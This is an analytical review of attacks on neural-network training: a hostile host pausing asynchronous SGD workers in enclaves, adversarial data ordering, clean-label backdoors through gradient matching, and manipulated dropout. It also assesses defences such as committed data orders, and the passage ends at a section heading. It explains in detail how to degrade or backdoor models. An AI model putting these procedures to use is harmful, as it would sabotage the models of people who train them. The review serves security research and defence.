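In the PyTorch experiment, the researchers trained the network normally, saved the converged model, reloaded it and started an attacking thread that applied the malicious updates directly, without a hostile scheduler. They consider this functionally equivalent to the attack through the scheduler, and it let them automate many experiments.

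The shortcut is reasonable when the host pauses a worker before that worker reads the parameters. By the time the worker resumes, the others have ended, so it reads a finished model that no other worker is changing, as the thread in the experiment does. Unlike in the experiment, however, the other workers in a real attack train the model without the paused worker for more than half of the run. This difference probably has little effect on the final accuracy, but the plotted results do not test it.

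The two experiments show that a host can pause and release enclave threads as the attack requires, and that the resulting updates would damage a trained network. The paper reports no run in which an operating system damaged a real model by pausing a worker inside an enclave.

### What the published code adds

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues also published their code. According to its description, it includes scripts that can carry out a full attack managed by the operating system while PyTorch trains, for both the indiscriminate and the label-biasing attacks with an old learning rate. The code only simulates the attack that relies on old parameters and many threads.

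The paper's appendix gives a running time of more than eight hours for the managed attack and 30 minutes for the simulations. The instructions in the code repository, *hogwild pytorch*, include an example with three worker processes, a limit of 350 and a target label. According to these instructions, the program simulates the side channels. The managed attack therefore actually schedules the workers during training, but it does not get its information about minibatches from page faults in an enclave. The paper gives no accuracy figures for such a run.

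The same code includes a setting for how long the network may recover after an attack. Anyone with the hardware could vary this setting to measure how close to the end of training the attack must occur.

The first author's website shows two badges that Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues received for this material, certifying that the code is available and that reviewers found it functional. Neither badge means that someone else reproduced the results, which would require a different badge. The enclave program passes its test if it finishes without crashing and the kernel log ends with the message "Attack complete".

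No independent group appears to have published a replication. Some later papers, such as *SIGY*, cite the attack as an example of what a hostile operating system can do, while others study different attackers. For instance, *Robustifying Asynchronous SGD via Soft Throttling* (Otsuka, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) deals with malicious workers that gain influence by sending updates faster than everyone else. Its results have little bearing on whether an honest worker with an old learning rate can ruin a model.

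### Attackers without administrator rights

*Game of Threads* assumes an attacker with full control of the operating system, but some of the attack needs less. AsyncShock runs as an ordinary library that Linux loads with the target program, and Weichbrodt and colleagues changed neither the program nor the operating system. They also tried pausing threads with ordinary Linux signals, which were too imprecise for a gap between two statements. That imprecision should matter much less for a gap of 150 epochs.

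The attacker must still be able to start the program or act under the same user account. On Linux, users can stop, resume and terminate their own processes without administrator rights, and the workers in the PyTorch example are separate processes. Someone who has taken over the account that runs the training job could therefore carry out the indiscriminate attack with standard commands, but would have reason to do so only if an enclave protected the model.

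This is harder for an attacker who only has an account on the same machine. But Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) showed in *Controlled Preemption* that such a user can still interrupt someone else's thread hundreds of times in quick succession, even if the thread is in an SGX enclave. The method exploits Linux's rules for sharing a processor fairly.

Linux records how much processor time each thread has used, adjusted for its priority. A thread that wakes from a long sleep gets a generous starting value, so that it can respond quickly. On the researchers' 16-core machine, this put it 12 milliseconds behind the other threads, and it could interrupt the running thread as long as it was more than 4 milliseconds behind. The attacking thread takes a very short turn, sleeps for a moment, wakes up and interrupts again. It can continue until it has used up the difference of 8 milliseconds. The number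 of interruptions is roughly

8 ms / (attacker's time per round − victim's time per round)

If the attacker uses 10 microseconds more than the victim in each round, it gets 800 interruptions. With the newer Linux scheduler, the median was 219 interruptions. Several attacking threads can take turns to keep the interruptions going indefinitely.

The attacking thread must run on the same processor core as its victim. To arrange this, Zhu and colleagues filled all other cores with dummy threads and then started the victim, which Linux placed on the free core. This method fails when the machine is already fully loaded, and it assumes that the attacker can choose when the victim starts.

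They tested it on cryptographic programs. While an enclave was decoding an RSA private key, they recovered 61.5% of the relevant memory accesses from one run and all of them from two, with about 99% accuracy. The Linux security team confirmed the problem but rated it a low-priority threat. A Linux setting prevents a thread that has just woken from immediately interrupting others, though it makes the system less responsive.

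Nobody has reported using this method against a training program. It is good for observing a thread in fine detail, but the attack with an old learning rate needs a pause that starts by epoch 150 and lasts until epoch 350. The fairness rules prevent such a long pause because the waiting thread soon becomes the one that has used the least processor time.

The attacker could slow the worker down instead. If he runs two busy threads on the worker's core, at the same priority as the worker, the worker gets a third of the core's time. When the other workers, running at full speed, finish epoch 350, it has reached only about epoch 117 and still uses a learning rate of 0.1. Linux would try to move the worker to a less busy core, so the attacker would have to load the other cores too, and load this one even more.

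But the slow worker would then go through its remaining 233 epochs alone, lower its learning rate twice and most likely repair the model before the main process passed it on. The privileged attacker avoids this by terminating the worker, but Linux does not let an ordinary user terminate someone else's process. An attacker without privileges could make the run slower and more expensive, but unless he found another way to end training early, the customer would probably still get a good model.

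## Steering the model towards one label by pausing chosen threads

A step with an outdated learning rate damages the model, but the host can't choose which labels the damaged model will favour. In Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues' focused attack, the host gains that choice by deciding when to pause a worker based on the images it has just drawn. Minibatches are random samples, so one occasionally contains far more pictures of, say, cats than usual. If the host holds back the worker with that minibatch until the end of training, the worker's oversized step pushes the model towards answering "cat". A second version of the attack uses a large number of threads instead of an old learning rate.

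### Waiting for a lopsided minibatch

Minibatch bias is the share of a minibatch that has one given label. CIFAR-10 has ten equally common labels, so the average is 10%. A worker in the attacked program draws its minibatch and then reads the model. The host stops the worker between these two operations, before the first learning-rate reduction. When the worker resumes, it computes a gradient from the finished model and the biased minibatch, and applies it at the old learning rate of 0.1.

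A second update by the same worker would add little, because its next minibatch would almost certainly be ordinary. To steer the model further, the host holds back several workers, each with its own lopsided minibatch, and releases them one after another. Each worker then starts from the model the previous one updated.

The host has to know how many target images a minibatch contains. The PyTorch program uses a constant seed, so the host can work this out in advance. If the seed is secret, the host can identify the images from page faults, because the program shuffles only a list of positions and leaves the images in place. This works when each item is roughly the size of a memory page (4 KB) or larger, and a CIFAR-10 image takes up 3 KB.

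The host also needs the labels. These may be public even if the customer's own images are not, for example because the customer has added a large public collection to the training set. The host can push the model towards a label without knowing what the label means, as long as it can tell that certain images share it.

### Why the minibatch shifts the predictions

An image classifier ends with one score per label, which a function called softmax turns into probabilities. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. If p is the predicted probability of a label, the gradient of the loss with respect to that label's score is p − 1 when the label is correct and p when it is not. Each score also includes an adjustable offset. Averaged over a minibatch, the gradient for a label's offset is

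(mean predicted probability of the label) − (share of the minibatch with that label)

Wang, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Secure Aggregation*, derive this formula and use it to recover how many images have each label from the gradients that participants in shared training send. The formula also explains the attack. SGD subtracts the gradient, so when a label is more common in the minibatch than the model predicts, the update raises the model's score for that label on every image.

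For an untrained network that gives each label 10%, a minibatch with 30% cats has a gradient of −0.2 for the cat offset. A trained network recognises most of the cats, so its mean prediction is also close to 30%. If it were perfectly certain and correct, the gradient would be zero for any minibatch. The push therefore depends on the doubt that remains. Suppose the network gives the correct label a probability of 1 − e and spreads e evenly over the other nine. With a target share of s, the gradient becomes

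−e · (10s − 1)/9

This is zero at 10%, −2e/9 at 30% and −e at 100%. With e = 0.05 and a learning rate of 0.1, a 30% minibatch raises the target's offset by only about 0.001, which would hardly change any prediction. Most of the measured effect must come from the rest of the network's roughly 11 million parameters.

The same factor applies to them. In a fully converged model, the average gradient over the whole training set is zero. If G is the average over the target images, the remaining images must average −G/9. A minibatch with target share s then has an expected gradient of

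G · (10s − 1)/9

A minibatch with 30% target images thus pushes the model about 22% as hard as one containing only target images. The calculation gives only the direction and size of the step, so it does not predict what happens if the step is large enough to overshoot.

### How often chance supplies one

With minibatches of B images and ten equally common labels, the binomial distribution gives the probability of exactly M target images:

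C(B, M) · 0.1^M · 0.9^(B−M)

where C(B, M) is the number of ways to choose M images out of B. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues calculated how many lopsided minibatches to expect if the first learning-rate reduction comes after 200 epochs. With 64 images per minibatch, 200 epochs of CIFAR-10 contain 156,250 minibatches. Their experiments reduced the rate after 150 epochs, however, which leaves a quarter fewer.

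| Minibatch size | Target images | Share | Expected in 200 epochs | Expected in 150 epochs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 128 | at least 26 | 20.3% | 28 | 21 |
| 64 | at least 18 | 28.1% | 6.0 | 4.5 |
| 64 | at least 19 | 29.7% | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 64 | at least 20 | 31.3% | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 32 | at least 13 | 40.6% | 1.7 | 1.3 |

The paper's "30%" at size 64 evidently means 19 images, since its estimate of one or two such minibatches fits 19 but not 20.

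These figures are for a single worker that goes through the whole training set in every epoch, as each worker in the PyTorch program does. Within 150 epochs, such a worker has about a 70% chance of drawing a minibatch with 19 target images and a 99% chance of drawing one with 18. More workers give the host more opportunities. A host that knows the seed can identify the best minibatch of the run in advance, but one that watches memory accesses must decide, when it sees a minibatch with 18, whether to use it or wait for one with 19.

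Larger minibatches make the attack harder because their composition varies less. At size 128, a 30% share requires 39 target images, and the expected number of such minibatches in 200 epochs is about 0.00001.

Tasks with only two labels also look like easier targets than tasks with many. If a spam filter had 50,000 training messages, half of them spam, about two of its 156,250 minibatches would contain at least 49 spam messages out of 64. By the same reasoning, such a minibatch would have 53% of the push of an all-spam one, compared with 22% for the best minibatches on CIFAR-10. ImageNet has more than a million pictures and 1,000 labels, so a minibatch of 64 with at least four pictures of a given label would turn up only about twice in 200 epochs. The paper didn't test either case.

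### The measured bias

To measure the effect on a real network, Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues used the same shortcut as for the indiscriminate attack, applying the malicious updates directly to a finished ResNet-18. They recorded how often the damaged model predicted the target label on the 10,000 validation images, of which 1,000 carry that label. An undamaged model does so about 10% of the time. The paper singles out three settings as practical, and gives results for target labels 1, 3 and 7 (car, cat and horse in the usual numbering):

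| Target label | 128 images, 20% bias, four threads | 64 images, 30% bias, two threads | 32 images, 40% bias, one thread |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (car) | 11.1% | 32.9% | 23.1% |
| 3 (cat) | 16.7% | 26.4% | 37.3% |
| 7 (horse) | 17.3% | 36.6% | 36.4% |

At size 128 the attack was weak, and for label 1 it barely worked even with four threads. At sizes 64 and 32 it raised the target label's prediction rate to roughly two to four times normal. Sanchez Vicarte had reported an increase to only about twice the normal rate in a December 2019 master's thesis.

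The difference between sizes 128 and 64 is larger than the gradient calculation predicts. Four updates using minibatches with 20% target images have the same total push as two using minibatches with 30%, 4/9 of G. But the workers update one after another, each starting from an already biased model. Once the model gives the target a mean probability above 20% on a worker's images, a 20% minibatch pushes the target's offset back down. This may be why all three rates at size 128 stayed below 20%. A single large step can overshoot the minibatch's target share, as the 36.6% from 30% minibatches suggests.

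Each percentage is an average over ten runs that started from the same saved model. The indiscriminate attack also makes some labels more common, but which ones is random, so chance is unlikely to explain an average increase for all three chosen labels. The averages don't show how reliable the attack is, because 37% could mean that most runs ended near 37%, or that a few ended near 100% and the rest hardly changed. In the full set of plots, larger minibatches gave more consistent results, with the target label becoming more common and the others less common. With minibatches of 32 images, the model tended to break down completely after enough malicious updates.

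The strong results would be hard to hide from a customer who tests the model. At a prediction rate of 37.3%, the model assigns the target label to 3,730 validation images, and at most 1,000 of those labels can be right. That means at least 2,730 errors and an accuracy of at most 72.7%, down from over 90%. At 17.3%, there could be as few as 730 errors, so accuracy could stay above 90%. The table doesn't give the accuracies, so it is unclear whether an attacker can shift the model noticeably towards one label without an obvious loss of accuracy.

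### Many small steps from the same parameters

A customer can block these attacks by keeping the learning rate where the host cannot make it go out of date. The third attack in the paper works without an old learning rate. It starts after the last reduction and proceeds as follows:

1. The host watches N workers and pauses each one when it has drawn a minibatch with enough target images, before it reads the model.
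2. When all N are ready, the host lets them read the same parameters and compute their gradients.
3. Only then does it let them apply their updates.

The parabola with steepness h = 100 shows why it matters that workers read the same parameters. At a learning rate of 0.001, 100 sequential steps bring the model almost exactly to the minimum. If 100 workers instead all compute their gradients at the same distance x from the minimum, their combined updates move the model to −9x, as would a single step at a learning rate of 0.1.

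This works only if the gradients point in similar directions. At the minimum of a real loss, gradients from ordinary minibatches point in all sorts of directions and largely cancel. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues found that even large numbers of stale updates did not noticeably change a converged model's accuracy. If N gradients have length 1 and the average cosine of the angle between any two is c, their sum has a length of about

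√(N + N(N − 1)c)

For 100 gradients, this is 10 when c = 0, 33 when c = 0.1, and 100 when they all point the same way, so even slight alignment makes a large difference. The host creates this alignment by choosing minibatches with the same bias, because each minibatch's gradient then contains a share of the same gradient G.

The paper supports alignment indirectly, by showing that it took fewer threads to damage the model when the minibatches were more lopsided. In *Stiffness*, Fort, Nowak and colleagues (2019) measured alignment directly in other networks. They computed the gradients for pairs of images and checked whether a small step that lowers the loss on one also lowers it on the other. During training, alignment was high between images with the same label and lower between images with different labels. Both fell towards zero once the network began to overfit (learning details of individual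 training images that do not help with new ones).

The first finding supports the attack, but the second may count against it, because a network at epoch 350 may well have reached that stage. The comparison is loose because Fort and colleagues used a different training method and left out batch normalisation, a standard component of ResNet-18.

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues tested the attack with minibatches of 32 images and label 0 as the target. The model started with an accuracy of 93% and predicted label 0 for 9.7% of the validation images. They tried these numbers of threads:

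| Minibatch bias | Threads tested |
| --- | --- |
| 20% | 100 to 1,000 |
| 30% | 100 to 1,000 |
| 40% | 25 to 600 |
| 100% | 20 to 50 |

The results, again averaged over ten runs, appear only as plots. Accuracy fell as the number of threads grew. The model also generally predicted label 0 more often, except when minibatches contained only images with that label. The attack can therefore both reduce a model's accuracy and steer it towards a label. The pattern agrees with the gradient formula, in which a minibatch containing only target images pushes the model towards the target label nine times as hard as one with 20% target images and three times as hard as one with 40%.

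### Are there enough threads?

The paper considers some of these settings practical because it expects about 1,000 minibatches of 32 with a bias of at least 28%. That count covers the 200 epochs before the first learning-rate reduction, but this attack can't start until after the last one. Between epochs 250 and 350, one worker would draw about 515 such minibatches, or roughly five per epoch. If every worker goes through the whole training set, as in the PyTorch program, the host could have hundreds of workers ready within an epoch or two. A worker would need about 116 epochs on average to draw a minibatch with a 40% bias.

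But with 1,000 workers, that program would go through the data 350,000 times in total, which is unrealistic for training a small image classifier. If the workers divided each epoch between them instead, 515 would be the total for all of them. At 28%, this is enough for several hundred threads, although each thread can hold only one minibatch and wastes any others it draws. At 40%, less than one minibatch would be expected over the last 100 epochs, while the smallest experiment used 25.

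The number of threads is a bigger obstacle. *ShadowSync* (2020) describes a training system that runs Hogwild! threads on each machine. Its developers chose 24 threads because the machines then ran out of memory bandwidth, so adding more barely increased the number of examples processed per second. *Deep Learning Models on CPUs* (2022) gives the example of a machine with 224 processor cores grouped into 8 to 32 workers. Memory limits the number of workers because each one needs room for the model. *Citadel* (2021) used 32 training enclaves in an evaluation and also assumed 32 workers in its comparison with Chiron.

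Memory is a further difficulty, because all N workers must hold a finished gradient before any of them applies it. For ResNet-18 at normal precision, one gradient takes about 45 megabytes, so 1,000 of them need about 45 gigabytes. The enclave in the paper's experiment had too little protected memory even for the CIFAR-10 training set, which is about 150 megabytes, although the researchers expected the next version of SGX to solve this.

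The paper cites two larger asynchronous training systems, Google's Downpour and Microsoft's Project Adam, which use tens to thousands of processors. A cloud company running such a job could control enough workers, but it would have to coordinate them across many machines. The paper claims that its enclave experiment validates both the many-thread attack and the indiscriminate one, but the experiment collected a lopsided minibatch from only one worker, so it supports the many-thread attack much less. On an ordinary shared-memory machine, the many-thread attack looks impractical with minibatch biases that arise by chance.

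Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues suggest, but did not test, another source of aligned gradients. Just after the last learning-rate reduction, the model is still adjusting, so gradients from different workers should all point roughly towards lower loss. A host could collect these gradients without observing minibatches, but the attack would still need many threads, and the attacker could not choose the label.

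### Too much of one label

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues tested how the share of target images in a minibatch affects the model's bias towards the target label. They used the attack with an old learning rate and minibatches of 128 images, of which 20% to 100% were target images. The bias grew up to a share of 50%. Beyond that, the results became unpredictable, although a minibatch with only target images should work best if lopsided minibatches cause the bias. Other target labels showed a similar pattern.

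The researchers considered whether the large learning rate caused the behaviour, but argue against this because the many-thread attack behaved the same way with a small learning rate. The argument is not convincing, since many small updates computed from the same parameters add up to one large step. The gradients are also most alike when the minibatches consist entirely of one label. Overshooting could therefore explain both results.

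They also suggest that the model has never been trained on such minibatches and so is not robust to them. Batch normalisation could be the reason, though nobody has tested this for the attack. During training, it subtracts the minibatch's mean from the values inside the network and divides by their spread. In a minibatch of only cats, this may remove much of what the cats have in common, which the network needs to recognise them. The finished model instead uses averages stored during training, so a gradient computed on the all-cat minibatch may affect its predictions quite differently.

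Research on other problems makes this plausible. *The Non-IID Data Quagmire of Decentralized Machine Learning* (2019) found that minibatch means differed between workers by 6 to 61% when the workers held different labels, and by 1 to 5% when each held a random sample. In *Batch Renormalization* (2017), a network did poorly when its training minibatches always contained two images of each label present. It improved when the program normalised each minibatch in two halves, with one image of each pair in each half. Repeating the attack on a network without batch normalisation would show whether the unpredictability above 50% disappears.

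## Attacking through the order of the training data

An attacker who controls the supply of training data can assemble a minibatch full of cats, whereas a host that only schedules threads has to wait for a worker to draw one. *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2021) showed that such an attacker can ruin a model, or plant a hidden behaviour in it, using only genuine, unaltered examples. The attack doesn't need asynchronous workers, so it also threatens synchronous training.

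### Why SGD needs a random order

If the program picks minibatches at random, their expected gradient equals the gradient over the whole training set, and the errors of individual steps tend to cancel. An attacker who chooses the order can make the errors add up instead.

Shumailov and colleagues show where the order enters with an expansion. Let g_j be the gradient of minibatch j at the starting parameters θ, and H_j the matrix that describes how this gradient changes as the parameters move. After one epoch with learning rate α, the parameters are

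θ − α · Σ_j g_j + α² · Σ_j Σ_{k<j} H_j g_k + …

The order of the minibatches affects only the second sum, in which each H_j multiplies the gradients of the minibatches that came before it.

Two examples with losses (x − 1)²/2 and (x + 1)²/2 have their lowest average loss at x = 0. From there, a gradient step with learning rate α on the first example and then one on the second moves x to −α². The reverse order moves it to +α². In both cases, the model ends slightly closer to the optimum for the example it trained on last.

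With α = 0.1 that difference is tiny, but it grows when similar examples come in long blocks. Fifty copies of the first example followed by fifty of the second leave the model at −0.99, almost the optimum for the second example alone. If the two alternate, the model settles within about 0.05 of zero. The expansion helps explain why order matters, but it can't be used to predict how much damage reordering does, because it is accurate only when α times the number of minibatches is small. Some of the paper's runs used α = 0.1 with over 1,500 minibatches per epoch.

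A small enough learning rate limits the harm that any data order can do. *Sampling without Replacement Leads to Faster Rates in Finite-Sum Minimax Optimization* (Das, Schölkopf and Muehlebach, 2022) analyses an adversary who knows every example's loss and the optimum and chooses the order for each epoch. For strongly convex losses with n examples and K epochs, the squared distance to the optimum still falls roughly as 1/K² once K is large. With random shuffling it falls as 1/(nK²), so the adversary can slow training a great deal but can't stop it.

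The theorem requires a learning rate of at most μ/(5nl²), where μ measures strong convexity and l limits how fast each example's gradient changes. For the hundred examples above, the limit is 0.002. At that rate, repeating the order with two blocks of fifty every epoch eventually leaves the model about 0.05 from the optimum instead of 0.99. Das and colleagues see their result as justifying the attack's effectiveness. It explains slower training, but the neural networks in the experiments took much larger steps, and some stopped learning altogether.

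### A second model as a guide

The attacker might control the operating system's file requests, the disk, the storage system or the software that samples the data. He has to be able to read the examples and their labels as they pass, but he doesn't need to know them beforehand or see the model. The attack has three steps:

1. During the first epoch, the attacker passes the data on unchanged, stores a copy and trains a small model of his own on it, called the surrogate.
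2. Before each later epoch, he computes the surrogate's loss on everything he has stored.
3. He sorts the data by this loss and sends it to the real model in an order of his choice, while he goes on training the surrogate.

The attacker can use an example's loss in place of its gradient, because the loss takes less computation and a badly predicted example usually has a large gradient. The losses can come from a surrogate model much weaker than the real one. Shumailov and colleagues used LeNet-5 as the surrogate in an attack on a ResNet-18, and found that an attacker who knew the real model's losses did no better.

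They tested four orders. One runs from low to high loss and another from high to low. "Oscillating inward" alternates between the two ends of the sorted list and works towards the middle, while "oscillating outward" starts in the middle and works towards the ends.

The attacker can apply each order in two ways. In batch reordering, he changes only the sequence of the minibatches. In batch reshuffling, he sorts the individual examples and cuts the sorted list into new minibatches. Reshuffling gives him much more variation to exploit, because averages over 32 random examples vary only about 18% as much as single examples do. Both methods use every example once per epoch, so counting examples would not expose either.

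### The measured loss of accuracy

The experiments used ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 (similar pictures with 100 labels) and a small text classifier on AG News, a collection of news articles sorted by topic. With minibatches of 32, test accuracy in percent was:

| Order | CIFAR-10, reshuffled | CIFAR-10, reordered | CIFAR-100, reshuffled | CIFAR-100, reordered | AG News, reshuffled | AG News, reordered |
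| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random (no attack) | 90.5 | 90.5 | 75.6 | 75.6 | 90.9 | 90.9 |
| Low to high | 30.1 | 79.1 | 20.5 | 54.0 | 59.3 | 90.4 |
| High to low | 31.0 | 79.7 | 21.2 | 51.5 | 56.5 | 91.8 |
| Oscillating inward | 28.9 | 78.2 | 31.4 | 51.8 | 89.2 | 91.1 |
| Oscillating outward | 26.1 | 78.7 | 18.0 | 53.1 | 65.9 | 90.9 |

Each figure comes from a single run. Shumailov and colleagues put the standard deviation at 1 to 3% for the image tasks and within 15% for text, so the small gains on AG News can't be distinguished from random variation.

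The figures also come from each run's best epoch, measured by test loss. According to the paper, the best epoch under reshuffling was always the first, before the attack began, and the image models performed close to random guessing in almost all later epochs. The attack on CIFAR-10 was therefore more destructive than the 26 to 31% figures suggest. This explanation fits CIFAR-100 less well, because the table lists training accuracies of 96% or more for the same models, which a network could hardly reach in one epoch.

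The reordering results call for more caution, because the attacker in these runs replayed minibatches stored in the first epoch. Image training normally crops and rotates each picture at random every time it is used, so that the network can't memorise it, but the replay reused the first epoch's crops and rotations. The preprint's appendix repeats the experiment with new minibatches and new random variations in every epoch. The loss of accuracy then almost disappeared, and was at most 1.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.2 on CIFAR-100 across minibatch sizes of 32, 64 and 128.

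Most of the damage in the reordering columns therefore probably came from repeating identical pictures. AG News has no crops or rotations to freeze, and reordering did no harm there. A run that replayed the frozen minibatches in random order would show whether this is right, but the paper doesn't report one. Fixed minibatches wouldn't necessarily look suspicious, because some public code already uses them. *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* (2024) found about 290 public code files that form minibatches before shuffling, compared with about 10,800 that shuffle first.

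Reshuffling still worked with fresh data. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to between 11 and 35% with minibatches of 32. On CIFAR-100 it fell to about 57 to 62% with minibatches of 32 and to 13 to 17% with minibatches of 128. Larger minibatches protect against an attacker who waits for a lopsided one to occur by chance, but not against an attacker who chooses which examples go into each minibatch.

### A single hostile epoch

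In another experiment, Shumailov and colleagues reordered the data only in epoch 10 of 100 and kept the order random in the rest. In the most damaging order, each minibatch contained a single label. They report that this reset the model's progress and that the effects lasted for more than 90 epochs. Even reordering intact minibatches from low to high loss left accuracy about 3% lower at epoch 100.

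One bad epoch can clearly undo much of the training before it. The evidence for lasting harm is weaker, since 3% is at the upper end of the run-to-run variation reported for the image tasks. The error bars in the plot show how accuracy varied between minibatches, not how it would vary between repeated runs. An attacker who wants to be sure of producing a bad model would do better to interfere near the end of training, as with the paused threads.

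### Clean minibatches that imitate poisoned ones

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a model shows when its input contains a certain pattern, called the trigger. An attacker normally plants one by adding training images that contain the trigger and carry the attacker's chosen label. Shumailov and colleagues achieve a similar effect with clean, correctly labelled images.

They use the fact that SGD sees a minibatch only through its gradient. If clean pictures happen to produce nearly the same gradient as poisoned ones, the model changes in nearly the same way. The attacker prepares a poisoned minibatch P that he never sends, and looks for a minibatch X from the real training set D that solves

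minimise over X ⊂ D: ‖∇L(P, θ) − ∇L(X, θ)‖²

where θ stands for the current parameters. Finding the best X is intractable, so the researchers drew 300 random candidates and kept the closest. If one random candidate in a hundred is close enough, 300 draws find at least one with a probability of 95%. They also filled up to 30% of each minibatch with unselected pictures, so that normal learning could continue.

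The paper argues that an attacker can approximate any gradient in this way if the covariance matrix of the gradients is non-singular, meaning that the gradients vary in every direction. Large networks don't meet this condition. VGG-16, the network under attack, has more than ten million parameters, but the gradients of 50,000 fixed pictures can span at most 50,000 directions. The evidence for the attack therefore comes from the experiments, which show that a rough match can be enough.

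The researchers trained VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 for ten epochs and then sent it the selected minibatches. They tried two triggers that each affected 30% of the picture: a flag-like pattern over the whole image and a set of nine white lines. The table gives the percentage of test pictures with the trigger that received the attacker's label, for three minibatch sizes:

| Training | 32 | 64 | 128 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
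| No attack | 10.9 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| Pictures with the trigger added | 99.7 | 99.6 | 99.7 |
| Clean pictures, flag, real model known | 91.0 | 77.1 | 69.5 |
| Clean pictures, flag, surrogate only | 56.3 | 48.8 | 68.1 |
| Clean pictures, lines, real model known | 33.9 | 25.0 | 21.8 |
| Clean pictures, lines, surrogate only | 17.6 | 16.6 | 16.2 |

Accuracy on normal pictures stayed at 78 to 83%, about the same as without an attack, so an ordinary test would not reveal the backdoor. The attack's success rate depended heavily on the trigger and the target label; for the flag trigger, the standard deviation across labels was 13 to 23 percentage points. The success rates in the paper's introduction, 91% and 68%, are each the best of three minibatch sizes.

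Shumailov and colleagues are also unclear about how many hostile minibatches these results took. Their text describes up to 20 for every 50,000 ordinary images over ten epochs, followed by 80 more, but the table caption mentions ten. They add that most models needed only three to five.

A trigger of fifty commas worked on the text classifier in 69% of cases with minibatches of 32, but in only 5% with minibatches of 128. Unlike reordering and reshuffling, the backdoor attack repeats some examples and leaves others out, so counting how often each example appears could expose it.

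The code is public, but there seems to be no published replication or rebuttal of these experiments. Later work has mostly built on them. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021), for example, matches gradients with minibatches from a different dataset and concludes that a trained model can't always be traced to one set of training examples.

### Choosing which neurons to drop

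Many networks are trained with dropout, which switches off a random share of a layer's neurons, often half, for each training example so that the neurons don't rely too much on each other. The finished model uses all its neurons. *Dropout Attacks* (Yuan, Oprea and Tan, 2023) studies an attacker who chooses which neurons to drop. The attacker must keep to the dropout rate and can't change the data, the values of the remaining neurons or any other part of training. The attack is called DropoutAttack, and some versions also require the labels.

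The crudest version always drops the most active neurons, which reduced the accuracy of a VGG-16 on CIFAR-100 from 60.9% to 1.0%, the same as random guessing. A subtler version sets aside 10% of the neurons in the last dropout layer and drops them for every picture except a few with the target label, about four or five in the whole CIFAR-100 run. These neurons therefore learn to favour that label whatever the picture shows.

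This is the main VGG-16 result:

| Measure | Normal training | Attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy over all labels | 60.9% | 61.2% |
| Share of target-label pictures recognised (recall) | 80.2% | 98.0% |
| Share of target-label predictions that were correct (precision) | 81.7% | 47.1% |

The attack is hard to detect from overall accuracy because each label makes up only 1% of the test pictures. On the standard test set of 10,000, the attacked model wrongly assigns the target label to about 110 pictures, compared with 18 for the normal model. Those 92 extra errors lower accuracy by less than one percentage point, and the attacked model also recognises 18 more of the pictures that have that label.

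The comparison somewhat favors the attack because the first column averages five runs, while the second reports only the attacked run, out of five, that best preserved accuracy. Yuan and colleagues argue that an attacker can also train several times and pick the best outcome. A cloud host might be able to do this, but someone who has only slipped a corrupted dropout routine into a software library could not. A follow-up on CIFAR-10 is more convincing because it averages five runs. Showing the separated neurons only ten pictures in one of the first five epochs reduced the target label's precision by about 20%.

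The implementation replaces the dropout layer and passes it the labels. The researchers admit that this takes about as much effort as modifying the training software itself. They suggest that an attacker might get the same result by manipulating the random number generator, but they didn't try it.

### What a scheduler could copy

A scheduling adversary can't choose what goes into a minibatch or which neurons to drop, but can make workers apply gradients computed from old parameters or use an old learning rate, which an attacker who only changes the data order can't do. Success rates from these experiments are therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on what scheduling attacks can achieve.

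The most relevant result for a scheduler is the one for reordering fresh, intact minibatches. A host does something similar when it stops several workers before they read the model and then releases them one at a time. Since sorting all the minibatches of every epoch lowered accuracy by at most 3.2 points, a host that can rearrange only a few at a time would probably achieve little unless it also used old gradients or learning rates.

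The host might achieve more through gradient matching, though nobody has tested this. The 300 candidates were drawn at random from the training set, much like honest workers' minibatches. A host could therefore hold back the workers whose minibatches best imitate a poisoned one and release them at the end. Three to five such updates might suffice. The host would have to recognise the pictures and their labels from outside the enclave, and train a surrogate good enough to predict their gradients in the finished model.

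### Committing to an order in advance

Shumailov and colleagues recommend that developers be able to show where the randomness behind their minibatches came from. One way is to fix the order before training in a form that others can check. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, propose to compute the seed from the data itself:

s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(d_a) ∘ r)

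Here H is a cryptographic hash function, which turns any input into a short, unpredictable code. The training examples are d₁ to d_a, ∘ joins the codes together, and r is a 32-bit number that the trainer chooses. A public generator turns s into the initial parameters and the order of the data. If the trainer changes one bit of one example, the whole order changes.

Choi and colleagues designed the scheme to catch a trainer who lies to an auditor about the data. They argue that it also rules out a deliberately sorted order, but they didn't test it against reordering attacks. Their statistical check takes little compute, but it only detects whether each example was used in the right segment of training between two saved copies of the model. In their main experiment, with the language model GPT-2, a segment was 1,000 steps long, so an attacker could sort the data within a segment unnoticed unless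 the auditor repeated that part of the training. The method also requires the data in advance, so it can't be used for online or reinforcement learning.

A customer who rents the machine should choose r, because the host could otherwise train with several values and deliver the worst model. The customer should also keep r secret until training ends, so that the host can't predict the minibatches. A 32-bit r is too short to stay secret, because a host that has the data could try all 4.3 billion values against the first few minibatches it observes.

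An enclave can enforce the order during training if it chooses the examples itself and checks each one on arrival. Each example's signature must cover its position in the dataset as well as its content, because otherwise the host could answer a request for one genuine example with another. To defend against DropoutAttack, Yuan and colleagues suggest either generating the random numbers in an enclave that signs them or using verifiable random functions, whose outputs come with a proof that anyone can check. They think recording every dropped neuron would add too much overhead.

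None of these measures restricts the scheduler in asynchronous training, because a worker can follow its committed order and still deliver its update late.

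## Delayed and malicious workers in training over a network

When the workers are separate machines, an attacker can delay an update without controlling an operating system. Whoever runs one of the machines can slow it down, and whoever carries the messages between them can hold them back. Encryption and signatures protect an update's content in transit but don't prevent delays. Whoever runs a machine can also send a false update.

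### Where training is asynchronous today

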